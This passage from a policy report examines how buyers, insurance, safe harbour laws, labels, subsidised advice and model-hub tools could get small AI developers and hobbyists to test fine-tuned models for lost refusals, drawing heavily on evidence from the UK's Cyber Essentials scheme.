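A trial would assign developers to these changes at random, which would avoid the selection effects in the start-up survey. If 5 per cent of developers ran the comparison unprompted, each group would need about 430 developers to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 10 per cent. Six groups and a control group that received nothing would require roughly 3,000 developers in total. Model hubs have far more, though many would not reply. Some groups should receive two changes together, because a letter might work only when it comes with a free test.

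Trials of this kind are rare. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments.

### Small firms that adopt early

The condition also helps explain why some small firms adopt a standard before larger ones do. One contract with a large buyer can be worth more to a supplier than the cost of adoption. An exporter may need a certificate because foreign customers cannot easily visit its factory or check its reputation. Research on ISO 9001 often identifies exports and competition as factors behind certification.

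Such links are easy to misread because firms that get certified may already be stronger. Bai, Bassi and colleagues (2026) found systematic differences between certified and never-certified firms in Rwanda, but on some outcomes the certified firms already differed before certification. The next step is a randomised trial of a programme that helps firms get certified. Until there are results, it will be unclear whether a small exporter's certificate is a cause of its foreign sales, a result of them, or just a sign that the firm is well run.

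Firms in regulated sectors have often already paid part of the fixed cost, because they have policies, keep records and employ somebody who is used to reading rules. In the UK survey, 54 per cent of finance and insurance businesses had a board member responsible for cyber security, compared with 20 per cent in retail and wholesale. Bessen and colleagues found that start-ups that had made changes to jobs, budgets or data because of the EU's data protection law were 24 percentage points more likely to have AI principles. One listed company interviewed by Hopkins and Booth spent more than six months of engineering time complying with that law and found that it handled data much better afterwards. However, careful firms may be more likely both to take the law seriously and to write principles, so complying with it may not have caused the difference.

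*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes an early adopter. The company has about ten people in development and related roles, makes training and support software for industry, and holds ISO certificates for information security and AI management. Its products fall outside the AI Act's high-risk categories, but its leaders decided to prepare for the high-risk requirements anyway. Jarvers is the company's AI governance officer, a position few firms of that size can afford.

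One firm that had already paid for two certificates was still selective about the remaining work. At a workshop there, the development team considered 14 requirements drawn from the Act. They gave priority to those that would help users or their own work, and saw those that mainly served outside verification as box-ticking. This is one company, studied by one of its own staff, but it suggests that developers are more likely to follow guidance that explains what each step does for the product.

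The three-person firm is more likely to face outside pressure to follow voluntary standards than many firms of its size. It sells to clinics, which have patients to protect and may start asking about safety, and medical device rules may apply in its sector. A firm of the same size that sells a companion chatbot directly to the public has no professional buyer to ask for test results.

### Where hobbyists differ from firms

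Hobbyists who fine-tune models gain almost nothing from adopting voluntary standards. They have no sales to increase and can abandon a model that causes trouble. They might in principle face more legal risk than a company, because limited liability doesn't protect their savings, but an injured person would first have to trace the harm to an anonymous account.

Some hobbyists document and test their models carefully, though on that reasoning they would adopt nothing that took any effort. They may do it out of curiosity or pride, or to earn the respect of other developers. Hobbyists also aren't paid for their time, so some may enjoy spending eight hours on a test, while others may drop the project because of it.

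Hardly any of the evidence on firms covers hobbyists. The UK survey excludes even sole traders, and Bessen and colleagues studied start-ups, most of them from a database of companies that had raised money. The link between size and harm is weaker for individuals. A firm with more staff usually has more customers, but a model one person uploads to a hub can reach far more people than the three-person firm reaches through its 20 clinics.

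## Incentives that make adoption worth the cost

A buyer's requirement is probably the strongest incentive for a small firm to follow voluntary guidance, because the firm loses the sale if it refuses. Insurance, legal protection and recognised labels can also help, but mainly for firms that buy insurance, have assets to protect or have customers who know the label. The best evidence comes from Cyber Essentials, the UK government's cyber security certificate. It costs a very small firm a few hundred pounds, yet after 12 years only about 1.4 per cent of businesses with one to nine employees hold it.

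### How Cyber Essentials works

The government launched the scheme in June 2014 to protect organisations of any size against common internet attacks. It covers five technical controls: firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, control over who can use which accounts, and malware protection. It is not designed to stop a skilled attacker targeting a particular firm.

For basic Cyber Essentials certification, a firm answers a questionnaire, a board member or equivalent signs the answers, and an assessor marks them. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the firm's systems. Firms must renew either certificate every year. Basic certification starts at £320 plus VAT, according to the National Cyber Security Centre's guide, *Cyber Essentials*. UK organisations with a turnover below £20 million also get free cyber insurance if they certify the whole organisation.

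The Cyber Essentials fee is low for a certificate. *How do you become cyber certified*, a guide from the accountants' institute ICAEW, puts the cost of ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for information security, at about £6,000 for the smallest businesses and up to about £30,000 for large ones. But the Cyber Essentials fee doesn't cover the work of meeting the controls. Among the 33 users interviewed for the government's evaluation, Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), the most common frustration was the cost of the changes they had to make.

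The scheme is only an analogy for AI guidance, because its five controls protect a firm's computers and accounts. The three-person firm with the medical chatbot could pass without checking whether its model still refuses harmful requests.

### How many firms hold a certificate

The government reports 61,430 Cyber Essentials certificates for the year to June 2026. *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (Muncaster, 2026) compares that figure with about 5.7 million small and medium-sized firms. The certificate total counts some organisations twice, because every holder of a Plus certificate must also have a basic one. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) therefore uses the 46,245 basic certificates, which equal about 0.8 per cent of all UK private businesses and 3.3 per cent of those with employees.

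| Employees | Certificates, year to June 2026 | As a share of businesses that size | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 16,555 | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| 10–49 | 16,237 | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| 50–249 | 9,151 | 23.8% | 20.2% |
| 250 or more | 4,302 | 51.6% | 45.6% |

These shares are probably somewhat too high. One organisation can hold several certificates, and charities and public bodies can certify but are not counted in the business totals. CyberSmart also has an interest in the scheme's success, as a founding signatory of a government pledge to promote it. But these problems are far too small to explain the gap between large and very small firms.

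Most holders stay in the scheme, and its main problem is recruiting firms. In the year to June 2026, renewals equalled about 87 per cent of the certificates issued the year before, and organisations took out about 12,400 new certificates. If the renewal rate and the number of new certificates stayed the same, the total would level off where lapses equal new certificates, at roughly 99,000, or 7 per cent of businesses with employees. New certificates rose by 29 per cent in a year, so the eventual level could be higher.

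The number of certificates also understates how many firms have the protections. In the government's survey, 24 per cent of UK businesses report controls in all five areas, and most of them evidently see no need for a certificate. A downstream developer might also run the refusal comparison without applying for a certificate, so a low number of certificates would not show that few developers tested their models.

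### What buyers can make suppliers do

When a buyer requires a certificate in its contract or tender, a supplier without one cannot win the work, so the supplier compares the cost of certification with the profit on the sale. The buyer doesn't need to understand the standard in detail, and the government doesn't need to find the supplier. In the adoption condition, the requirement raises *S*, the profit on extra sales.

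The UK government has used this method since 2014 for central government contracts that involve personal information or certain IT products and services. In late 2023, Pye Tait Consulting asked 604 current and former certificate holders for their main reason for first certifying. Thirty-five per cent named a contractual requirement and 17 per cent a customer requirement, so about half certified mainly because someone required it. Sixteen per cent mainly wanted better security. The evaluation's summary attributes the 35 per cent to government contracts, but the answer option didn't specify the type of contract, so some may have been with private companies.

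A contractual requirement was the leading reason for certifying even among organisations with fewer than ten employees, again at 35 per cent. This is fairly strong evidence that buyers can get very small firms to certify, though the survey was not a random sample. It also included only organisations that had certified at some point, so it does not show how many suppliers faced the same requirement and gave up on the contract.

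The reasons firms give when they apply suggest a smaller effect. By CyberSmart's count, 29 per cent of certificates in the four quarters to June 2026 followed a requirement from a customer, insurer, regulator, grant provider or contract. Another 40 per cent of applicants wanted to give customers confidence. Some of them may have been responding to pressure that was never written into a contract, so 29 per cent probably understates the share prompted by outside pressure.

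According to Muncaster, the government reported that no organisation certified in the past year because a customer had asked, but this is almost certainly an artefact of the form. "Required by a customer" fell from 94 certificates in one quarter of 2023 to zero in every quarter since April 2025, while requirements in commercial contracts continued to rise. As CyberSmart suggests, the answers offered on the form probably changed.

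Private buyers now account for slightly more certificates than the government does. In the year to June 2026, about 5,700 certificates followed a requirement in a commercial contract, and about 5,300 followed a requirement in a government contract. Two years earlier, the government had accounted for slightly more. This matters for AI because many small developers sell to companies but never to a government.

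The UK is now trying to push the requirement further down supply chains. Over 230 businesses have signed its Cyber Resilience Pledge. Under the *Government Cyber Resilience Pledge Pack*, signatories must check which suppliers have the certificate and take a "risk-based approach" to requiring it. They can exempt a supplier if they get adequate assurance in another way. These terms are weaker than Muncaster's description of the pledge, which says signatories must demand the certificate throughout their supply chains. If each of the 230 got 50 uncertified suppliers to obtain the certificate, the pledge would add 11,500 certificates, nearly as many as all the new ones issued last year.

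The Ministry of Defence is stricter. It has asked all its industry partners to reach the lowest level of its own certification by 31 December 2026, and that level includes Cyber Essentials for the relevant business-critical systems, according to Defence Digital's *Building cyber resilience in the UK one step at a time* (2026).

Requirements tend to weaken as they pass from one supplier to the next. Only 15 per cent of the certificate holders in the 2023 survey required certification of their own suppliers and planned to continue, while 51 per cent neither required it nor were considering it. Most of those interviewed had no time or resources to help an uncertified supplier. Small firms may also worry that a much larger supplier would ignore them, which could discourage downstream developers from pressing upstream ones for safety information.

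A buyer can also ask for the wrong thing. Some certificate holders described the scheme as a "tick-box" exercise for winning contracts. A clinic that asked the three-person firm for a policy document would get one, probably adapted from a template. If it asked for the model's refusal rates before and after fine-tuning, the firm would have to run the test or invent the figures. The second request takes the clinic no more effort, though somebody there would have to know how to interpret the rates.

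### Lower prices and free certificates

The government has also tried reducing the cost. This report classes that as support, but it has become part of how the scheme recruits firms. From November 2026, small and medium-sized firms get a 75 per cent discount, paying £80 to £125 plus VAT, according to DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026). Signatories of the pledge can refer groups of their smaller suppliers for free certification, and selected suppliers will also get a free adviser.

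An earlier programme offered free Cyber Essentials Plus certification to small organisations in particular sectors. It began in 2023 with charities and legal aid firms. In *Helping vulnerable orgs ‘slam the door shut’ on most common cyber attacks* (2024), IASME, the company that runs the scheme for the government, announced that the programme would extend to small businesses working on fundamental AI technologies. The NI Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber Essentials Funded Programme* describes a later round open to companies with 1 to 49 employees that developed fundamental AI or used AI in innovative ways for public safety and health, defence or security. The three-person firm might have qualified if it were in the UK.

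In the first round, each organisation received 20 hours of an assessor's help but had to buy any extra software or hardware itself, according to Computer Weekly's *Vulnerable organisations to get free Cyber Essentials support*. For a team of three who would otherwise have to work out the technical terms alone, that help is likely to be worth more than the fee.

The new discount will help show whether even small charges put firms off. It cuts the lowest fee by £240, which is small compared with almost any firm's revenue. A sharp rise in certificates for the smallest firms in 2027 would suggest that such charges do matter. If the number hardly changed, the obstacle would more likely be the work, a lack of demand or not knowing about the scheme. But the pledge is expanding at the same time, so the totals alone will not separate the effect of the lower price from that of pressure from buyers.

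### Do certified firms suffer fewer attacks?

In a 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a UK government minister said that organisations with a Cyber Essentials certificate are 92 per cent less likely to claim on their cyber insurance than those without one, and presented this as proof that the scheme works. Earlier claims data, from 2022, showed 80 per cent fewer claims among certified organisations than among those with the same insurance policy but no certificate.

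Comparing holders of the same policy removes some differences between the groups, but not the most important one, which is that organisations that choose to certify may already be more careful. Suppose that careful firms make 1 claim a year per 100 firms, careless firms make 10, and only careful firms get the certificate. If one in ten of the uncertified firms is careful, the uncertified group makes 9.1 claims a year per 100 firms. Certified firms would then make 89 per cent fewer claims than uncertified firms, even if the certificate had no effect.

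The scheme probably prevents some attacks. Pye Tait Consulting cite a 2015 study by Such and others in which the five controls mitigated 99 per cent of internet-originating vulnerabilities, and none were mitigated without them. But a test of the controls is weak evidence of what certification adds, because many firms would have had the controls anyway. Certificate holders thought it highly likely that they would have had them without certification.

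The minister also said that organisations that require the certificate from third parties have fewer incidents involving those third parties. The government's evaluation, published the same day, offers little support for this claim. Of the 315 certificate holders who answered a question about it, 8 per cent had noticed a reduction in incidents since they began using the scheme to manage supply chain risk, 35 per cent had not and 57 per cent could not tell. Serious incidents are rare enough that a real reduction could easily go unnoticed, so these answers do not show that the requirement failed either.

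A better study would offer free certification to a random half of the firms that applied for it and compare claims in both halves. An equivalent study of AI guidance would be easier, since researchers could test the developers' models directly instead of waiting for incidents.

### Insurance

An insurer can encourage good practice by charging careful firms less or refusing to cover careless ones. It asks about a firm's practices, estimates the likely claims and sets a premium. The firm adopts a practice if the saving exceeds the cost. In *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?*, Woods and Moore write that insurers also prescribe security measures and help after an incident, but that market dynamics limit how much this achieves.

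Insurance could give the three-person firm a much stronger financial reason to follow the guidance. Without insurance, following it saves the firm at most $1,000 a year in expected damages. If the firm had $1 million of liability cover, and the guidance again halved a 2 per cent yearly chance of a $2 million incident, the insurer's expected payout would fall from $20,000 a year to $10,000. The insurer could then cut the premium by $10,000 and be no worse off, which would cover more than half the $19,000 that the guidance costs.

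But a firm that cared only about profit would not buy this policy. It would pay at least $10,000 a year, mostly to cover compensation to patients that it could otherwise avoid paying by going bankrupt. The incentive therefore depends on the firm being required to have the cover, for example by a clinic, a landlord or a law. Once a clinic requires it, the insurer can do the checking, which may suit a clinic with nobody able to judge a model.

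The insurer must also be able to tell careful firms from careless ones, or it will charge both the same and the careful firms will gain nothing. Inspecting a model might cost an insurer $1,000 or more, which is reasonable for a policy that costs $10,000 but not for one that costs $500. Small developers are therefore more likely to get a questionnaire, which they can complete without having done the work it covers. A standard test with a published result would help because the insurer could check the result cheaply.

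In cyber insurance, a firm's security practices affect both the price of cover and whether the firm can get it. An expert quoted by the insurance magazine Assured (2025) said that some firms cannot get a quote without showing that they follow a recognised framework. In the same article, Woods, who also works for the insurer Coalition, said that its underwriters adjust premiums according to a firm's controls. A small Yorkshire solicitors' firm, one of Pye Tait Consulting's case studies, found that Cyber Essentials made it easier to buy separate cyber insurance.

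Insurers still account for few certificates. In the year to June 2026, about 900 of the 46,000 applicants, or 2 per cent, gave an insurer's requirement as their reason for applying. Insurers also have less leverage when cover gets cheaper, because a discount for good practice is worth less and an insurer that asks difficult questions may lose the customer to one that doesn't. Assured reports that US cyber premiums fell by 2.3 per cent in 2024, to $7.1 billion.

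Part of the insurance market has moved towards refusing to cover AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for US insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A blanket exclusion gives developers no reason to follow guidance, because careful and careless developers lose the same cover. It could still have an indirect effect if developers then look for a specialist policy.

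Specialist insurers consider developers' practices. Armilla, which launched AI liability cover with underwriters at Lloyd's of London in 2025, assesses a model before insuring it and covers losses if its performance later falls well below that assessment. AIUC, a US start-up, links cover for AI agents to audits against its own standard. It is unclear whether many small developers buy either product. Insurers also have few past claims on which to base premiums, because verifiable cases of harm from modified models are scarce. Premiums based on guesswork may not reward the practices that reduce risk.

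### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects a firm from some liability if it followed a named standard. After an incident, the firm can avoid or reduce a claim or penalty by showing the court or regulator that it had followed the standard. In the adoption condition, a safe harbour raises *P*, the value of legal protection.

Four US state laws show how much the details matter. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a business a defence against tort claims that poor security caused a data breach. To qualify, the business must have a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework or the ISO 27000 series. What the programme must contain depends on the size and resources of the business. The defence does not cover claims for breach of contract.

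Texas wrote its 2025 cybersecurity law, SB 2610, for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. It protects them only from exemplary damages, which courts award to punish a defendant rather than compensate the victim. To qualify, a business must meet requirements that increase with its size. A business with fewer than 20 employees needs simple measures such as password policies and staff training. One with 20 to 99 must follow a basic set of controls from the Center for Internet Security, and larger ones must follow a full cybersecurity framework.

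The two AI laws work differently because only the state attorney general can enforce them. Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act prohibits a short list of intentional abuses, such as developing a system to encourage self-harm. A developer has a defence if it finds a violation through its own testing, or through internal review while substantially complying with NIST's generative AI profile or a similar framework. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered systems that make important decisions about people, such as those on jobs or loans. It offered a defence to those who found and corrected a violation while following NIST's AI framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent.

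| Law | Protection | In force at the end of 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2018 | Defence against tort claims over a data breach | Yes, since November 2018 |
| Texas SB 2610, 2025 | No exemplary damages over a data breach | Yes, since September 2025 |
| Texas AI law, 2025 | Defence against the attorney general | Yes, since January 2026 |
| Colorado AI law, 2024 | Defence against the attorney general | Apparently not |

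Colorado's legislature postponed its law to 30 June 2026 and then, before that date, appears to have replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions that starts in January 2027. A developer who had adopted NIST's framework to qualify for the Colorado defence would have done the work without getting the protection. This risk makes some firms wait until the rules are settled.

None of the four laws offers much to the three-person firm. The cybersecurity laws cover data breaches, so they would not help if the chatbot gave dangerous advice. The Texas AI law prohibits intentional abuses, which would not include weakening a model's refusals by accident. A small developer who modifies a model carelessly faces legal risk mainly from ordinary tort claims, and neither AI law protects against those.

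Even an ideal safe harbour would be worth little to a firm with few assets. Suppose a state gave the three-person firm complete protection from patients' claims if it followed the guidance. With only $100,000 to lose and a 2 per cent chance of an incident, the firm would gain $2,000 a year, plus any saving in legal fees. It would also save $1,000 by keeping more of its clinics, bringing the benefit to $3,000, far below the $19,000 cost. For a larger company with millions to lose, the same protection could easily justify the cost.

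A safe harbour can also leave injured patients with no compensation, since an incident could still happen in the year after the firm followed the guidance. Legislators can limit this by protecting firms only from punitive damages, as SB 2610 does, but that also weakens the incentive. A safe harbour can reward the wrong work too, because if a firm qualifies by having a written programme, it will write one whether or not anybody tests the model.

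Evidence that any of these laws changed behaviour is hard to find. Ohio's has been in force long enough for a study comparing security practices in Ohio and similar states before and after 2018. SB 2610 allows a cleaner comparison between businesses with just under 250 employees and those with just over, since only the smaller ones gain the protection. Until someone does this work, it is reasonable to assume that the laws have little effect on very small firms. A firm can't respond to a law it doesn't know about, and many have not even heard of the guidance.

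### Guidance as evidence of reasonable care

Williams and colleagues suggest that courts may use guidance to judge whether a developer took reasonable care, even where no safe harbour exists. If an official document recommends comparing a model's refusals before and after every fine-tune, a developer who skipped the test will find it harder to argue that nobody could have known to run it. Running the test gives a developer evidence of care, though it doesn't guarantee a successful defence.

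US courts have long held that following common practice does not always protect a company from liability. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the court still held the owner liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Courts could apply the same reasoning to downstream developers, even if hardly any of them run the comparison.

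The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later expressed the idea as a formula. A defendant is negligent if

*B* < *p* × *H*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *p* is the reduction in the chance of harm, and *H* is the size of the harm. The refusal comparison costs the three-person firm about $730, and an incident would do $2 million of harm. The firm would therefore be negligent to skip the test if it lowered the yearly chance of an incident by more than about 0.04 percentage points. A firm that counts only its own losses, which are up to $200,000 in damages and lost clinics, would need a reduction of about 0.4 percentage points before the test paid for itself. Courts seldom do this arithmetic, but it shows why the law can demand a precaution that a firm's own interest does not.

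Williams and colleagues add two factors that make the incentive stronger or weaker for particular developers. The risks of a modification may be easier to foresee when it targets one domain, so a firm that fine-tunes for medicine has less excuse for missing them than one that makes a general-purpose change. A contract can also shift the cost of liability between the upstream and downstream developer, for instance if one agrees to cover the other's losses. A small firm that accepts a large provider's standard terms may take on liability without noticing.

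The threat of lawsuits is a weak incentive for small developers. It works only if a victim can link the harm to the modification, a lawyer is willing to sue a firm with $100,000, and the developer worries about lawsuits in advance. The threat could have more effect through the developer's customers. A clinic has more to lose than its supplier, and its lawyer might insist that the supplier follow the guidance if the lawyer knew about it.

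### Labels and the market for assurance

A label works when buyers prefer products that carry it and careless sellers find it hard to get. Buyers usually cannot tell a carefully tested medical chatbot from an untested one, so without a label both sell for the same price and the careful developer earns nothing extra for the testing it paid for.

The commercial benefit of Cyber Essentials certification depends on the buyer. In the 2023 survey, 61 per cent of certificate holders said they were more likely to choose a supplier that also had one, compared with only 23 per cent of organisations that had never been certified. Only 17 per cent of UK businesses recognise the scheme's name, so most buyers cannot reward certification. Sixty-nine per cent of holders thought it had made them more competitive, at least to a limited extent, but the smallest organisations noticed this effect less than small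 and medium-sized ones.

An AI label can also go out of date sooner than a yearly cyber certificate. The three-person firm might fine-tune its model again a month after the audit, and the new version might comply with requests that the old one refused. A label would therefore have to apply to a single version of the model, and each new version would need a fresh test. The firm could manage this with an automated test that takes a day, but not with an audit that takes a week.

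DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the UK that sell AI assurance, meaning checks on whether AI systems are trustworthy, and estimates that the market added £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent firms are a relatively small part of that market. The department expects them to help firms that lack the skills to check their own systems, as most small developers do, but being able to hire an assurance firm does not give a developer a reason to pay for one.

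Certification involves a trade-off between price and rigour. The basic level of Cyber Essentials is cheap because firms assess themselves, but some users said that this risks devaluing the certificate. About a third of holders go on to the independently tested level. A similar structure could suit downstream developers, with a cheap label for publishing the refusal comparison and a more expensive one for an independent test. Without occasional spot checks, the cheap label would attract developers who had invented their results.

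### When voluntary guidance becomes compulsory

An incentive makes guidance compulsory in practice when a firm could not stay in business without adopting the guidance, which depends on how many of its customers insist. If one of the three-person firm's 20 clinics required the guidance, the firm would do better to lose that clinic's $10,000 a year than to spend $19,000 on following it. If two did, following the guidance would cost slightly less than losing them, but the firm could survive either choice. If all 20 did, the firm would have to comply or close. A supplier that sells only to the Ministry of Defence faces much the same choice over Cyber Essentials.

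Some people will see this as a success. One very small business told Pye Tait Consulting that "the government approach of asking nicely is not working" and that organisations respond only when somebody makes them. On this view, the important thing is that the developer tests the model, and a contract can achieve that without new legislation. Buyers can also concentrate on the suppliers who pose the most risk, and a firm that objects to the terms can look for other customers, whereas it would have to comply with a law.

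The opposing view is that requiring compliance through contracts imposes the costs of regulation without its safeguards. Officials write guidance as advice, often in loose terms, and no legislature debates whether a three-person firm should bear the cost of following it. If a hospital reads the guidance too strictly, the firm has no regulator to appeal to, and each buyer may demand different proof of compliance. Large competitors can spread the cost over more sales. Some small suppliers will stop bidding, and surveys of certificate holders will not count them.

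Both views are partly right, but for accidental harm the first seems stronger as long as buyers ask for a cheap, specific test. Losing a contract over an eight-hour comparison is much less unfair than losing one over a $39,000 certification. The objection is stronger when buyers demand a whole management system from a firm whose product could hardly hurt anyone.

If small firms adopt voluntary guidance mainly because large buyers give them no choice, its success is due partly to those buyers' power. Publishing guidance will then achieve little in markets without such buyers, such as companion chatbots sold to the public. A government could reach those developers through the law but not through its own purchasing.

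These incentives affect hobbyists even less, because they have no contract to lose, no business to insure and little reason to expect a lawsuit. A label might appeal to those who want other developers' respect, if it were free and took only a few minutes to earn.

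## Support that makes guidance cheaper to follow

Governments can make guidance cheaper to follow by helping developers individually, for example with an adviser or a voucher, or by getting help built into tools that developers already use. Built-in help costs much less per developer and reaches newcomers without anyone having to find them. But few developers may use an optional tool. In May 2022, only 16.5 per cent of active GitHub users had turned on two-factor login. When GitHub began requiring it for selected contributors, nearly 95 per cent of them complied.

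### Help for one developer at a time

Short guidance and templates are the cheapest form of individual help because, once a government has written them, it can give them to any number of developers at almost no extra cost. A good template might save the three-person firm several hours on its policy and register. But the firm has to find the guidance and templates first, and no template can show whether a model still refuses harmful requests.

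An adviser can look at a developer's product and explain which parts of the guidance apply to it. This would help developers who doubt that any of the guidance applies to them. Governments can pay advisers directly, as the free Cyber Essentials programme did, or give firms vouchers to buy advice. However, advisers usually cannot obtain information that the upstream developer keeps secret.

In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tests a new product under a regulator's supervision and learns how the rules apply to it. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI and gives small firms priority. A place in one could help the three-person firm more than any document, because the advice comes from the authority that enforces the rules. But officials have to study each product, so a sandbox can serve dozens of firms, not tens of thousands.

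A new scheme in Manchester offers small firms a free two-day programme on the legal, ethical and operational risks of AI and a charter mark to work towards, according to Manchester Metropolitan University's *New charter helps SMEs to adopt AI responsibly* (2026). The university announced the scheme, which has more than £6 million of public funding, in November 2026. Firms that earn the mark must pass an audit every year. They can also train as auditors, which might let the scheme grow without the university hiring many more staff.

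The charter is mainly for firms that use AI. The announcement mentions data protection, intellectual property, transparency and bias, but not the testing of modified models. The scheme is too new to have uptake figures. If all the funding went on the charter and 2,000 firms earned the mark, it would cost £3,000 per firm. Sending one person for two days would take the three-person firm about 16 hours, twice as long as the refusal comparison.

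### Subsidised advice in a randomised trial

About a decade ago, the UK's Growth Vouchers Programme tested subsidised business advice on a large scale. It was unrelated to AI, but it assigned the subsidy at random, which makes its results unusually reliable.

*Does subsidising business advice improve firm performance?* (Nunez Chaim, Overman and Riom, 2024) describes a programme in which more than 20,000 small and medium-sized firms completed an assessment of their needs and chose an area of advice, such as marketing, finance or digital technology. The programme offered 15,207 of them, chosen at random, a voucher for half the cost of advice, up to £2,000. The control group got only the assessment.

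Only one in three firms with a voucher used it, according to What Works Growth's *Lessons for business support schemes from a large RCT in the UK*. Those firms had 8.2 per cent higher turnover than the control group, but only for a year, and employment did not change. If the unused vouchers had no effect, the average gain in turnover across all firms offered one was less than 3 per cent.

The programme also struggled to attract firms. About a third of the applications arrived in the last of its 15 months, during a large marketing campaign. More applicants dropped out when the assessment was in person or by phone than when it was online, but those who completed an in-person or phone assessment were much more likely to use a voucher. What Works Growth suggests that talking to somebody may have produced more relevant advice. It may also have put off firms that would not have used a voucher anyway.

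A similar voucher for AI guidance would probably do worse. Each voucher in the trial covered a single area of advice, which the firm had to choose beforehand, according to the AEA RCT Registry entry. Most firms chose marketing, the only area where turnover rose. A developer who doesn't know that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals would have no reason to choose safety testing over marketing. Two-thirds of firms left their voucher unused even though the advice might have increased their own sales, so an even smaller share is likely to use one for a test that mainly protects other people.

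The voucher also paid only for advice. Most of the three-person firm's estimated cost is its own staff's time, and the firm still has to carry out the guidance after an adviser explains it.

When Nunez Chaim and colleagues estimated the trial's effects by matching each supported firm with an unsupported one that looked similar on paper, they overestimated the effects on turnover and employment, and the error grew over time. An AI support programme evaluated this way could appear successful without having changed anything.

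Other evidence on business advice is mixed. What Works Growth's *Evidence Review* (2016) found a positive effect on at least one outcome in 14 of 23 evaluations. A study that measures several outcomes can easily meet that standard, and any evaluations that relied on matching may have overstated the benefits. Hands-on programmes may work better than light-touch ones, but only one study had compared them.

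### Telling developers about a specific fault

General advice doesn't help a developer whose model is fine, so a government or a hub could test models and contact only the developers whose models have lost safeguards. Two groups of researchers tried something similar in 2016 with internet security flaws.

Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2016), in *Hey, You Have a Problem*, found known flaws in 43,865 sites that used the publishing software WordPress and previously unknown flaws in another 925 sites. They divided the sites into five equal groups and kept one as a control. For each of the other four, they sent reports to a different kind of recipient: general addresses such as info@, the contact registered for the site's domain, the hosting company, or trusted third parties such as national computer emergency teams. They sent emails every two weeks for a month and tested the sites at least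 once a day.

Only 2,064 of the 35,832 reports, or 5.8 per cent, reached anyone. When a site's owner read the report, there was about a 40 per cent chance of a fix. In the most successful WordPress group, where the researchers wrote to the registered contact, the reports led to fixes on about 280 additional sites, or 3.1 per cent of the group. After a month, 74.5 per cent of all sites still had their flaws, and most of the fixes on the others would have happened without a report. The five largest hosting companies, which hosted about a quarter of the sites, did not react.

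For *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li, Durumeric and colleagues notified thousands of organisations about flaws in their networks, including industrial control systems exposed to the internet. They varied whom they contacted, how much detail they gave and whether they translated the message. Writing directly to the registered contact with full details worked best, but most contacts took no action, and those who did often fixed only part of the problem.

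The two studies had different results on how best to write such messages. Reminders helped in the trial by Stock and colleagues but not in the one by Li and colleagues. Stock's team later sent the control group emails containing all the details, which did worse than the earlier emails with a link. The results may differ because website owners and network operators respond to different things. Most faults remained in both trials.

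A model hub can contact developers more easily than these researchers could, because every model belongs to an account and the hub can show its owner a warning at the next login or upload. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) describes finding reliable contact details at scale as a continuing challenge. If a warning reached 80 per cent of owners and 40 per cent of those acted, about a third of the faulty models would improve. If it reached only 5.8 per cent, as the website reports did, the figure would be about 2 per cent. The 40 per cent may be optimistic, since people who open a stranger's security report are probably more careful than most. Warnings also won't reach owners who have abandoned their accounts.

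Sending a fix with the warning may also help. The WordPress flaws already had patches, and 25.8 per cent of the affected sites had fixed them by the end of the study, compared with 12.6 per cent of sites whose flaws had no existing patch. The sites differed in other ways, so the patches may not explain the gap. But a hub that attached a repaired version of the model to its warning, or a script like the quick repair in *SafeTune*, would leave the developer with much less to do.

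Notices alone had produced disappointing results, so in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) studied a stricter approach, which quarantines a vulnerable resource until its owner fixes it. A hub could similarly hide a model from search results until its developer had looked at the test. That would give the developer a reason to act, but it would go beyond support.

### What hubs and upstream developers can build in

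A prompt reminds developers of a task while they are doing related work. Hugging Face recommends a structure for model cards and has a tool for writing them, but Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, found that the platform did not check a card's contents when someone published a model. They built DocML, an extension for the notebooks in which many data scientists write code, to encourage people to complete a model card during development. In a laboratory study with 16 participants, those offered the tool thought more deliberately about the model's context and ethical problems. A laboratory study this small is weak evidence about what hobbyists will do on their own.

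Prompts may help least with the sections developers find hardest to write. Hugging Face's user research, cited by Liang and colleagues, found that these were the sections on limitations and uses, so an empty heading is likely to produce a stock disclaimer. Good examples could help a little. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found explicit sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular model cards. For a fine-tuned model, a hub could instead ask for the refusal rates before and after fine-tuning.

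A default filter is separate software that checks what goes into a model or comes out of it, so fine-tuning the model does not weaken the filter. The model card for the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4 describes using the model with a safety checker from Diffusers, the software library that many people use to run it. A filter supplied with a language model could block some of the harmful answers that a medical chatbot started giving after fine-tuning, even if its developer never noticed the change.

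If upstream developers published a refusal test with each model, including the original model's result and a program to score the answers, the comparison would take the three-person firm far less than eight hours. A hub could run the test itself on every new fine-tune that names its parent model, but it would have to pay for the computing power and would miss those that don't.

When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the provider has both the original and the fine-tuned version, so it can run the comparison as soon as training finishes and show the customer both scores. The imagined maker of the school app, who had no reason to suspect a problem, would then learn of it. The upstream developer cannot do this for downloaded weights, so the warning would have to come from the training software. A popular fine-tuning library could run a short test by default at the end of every job.

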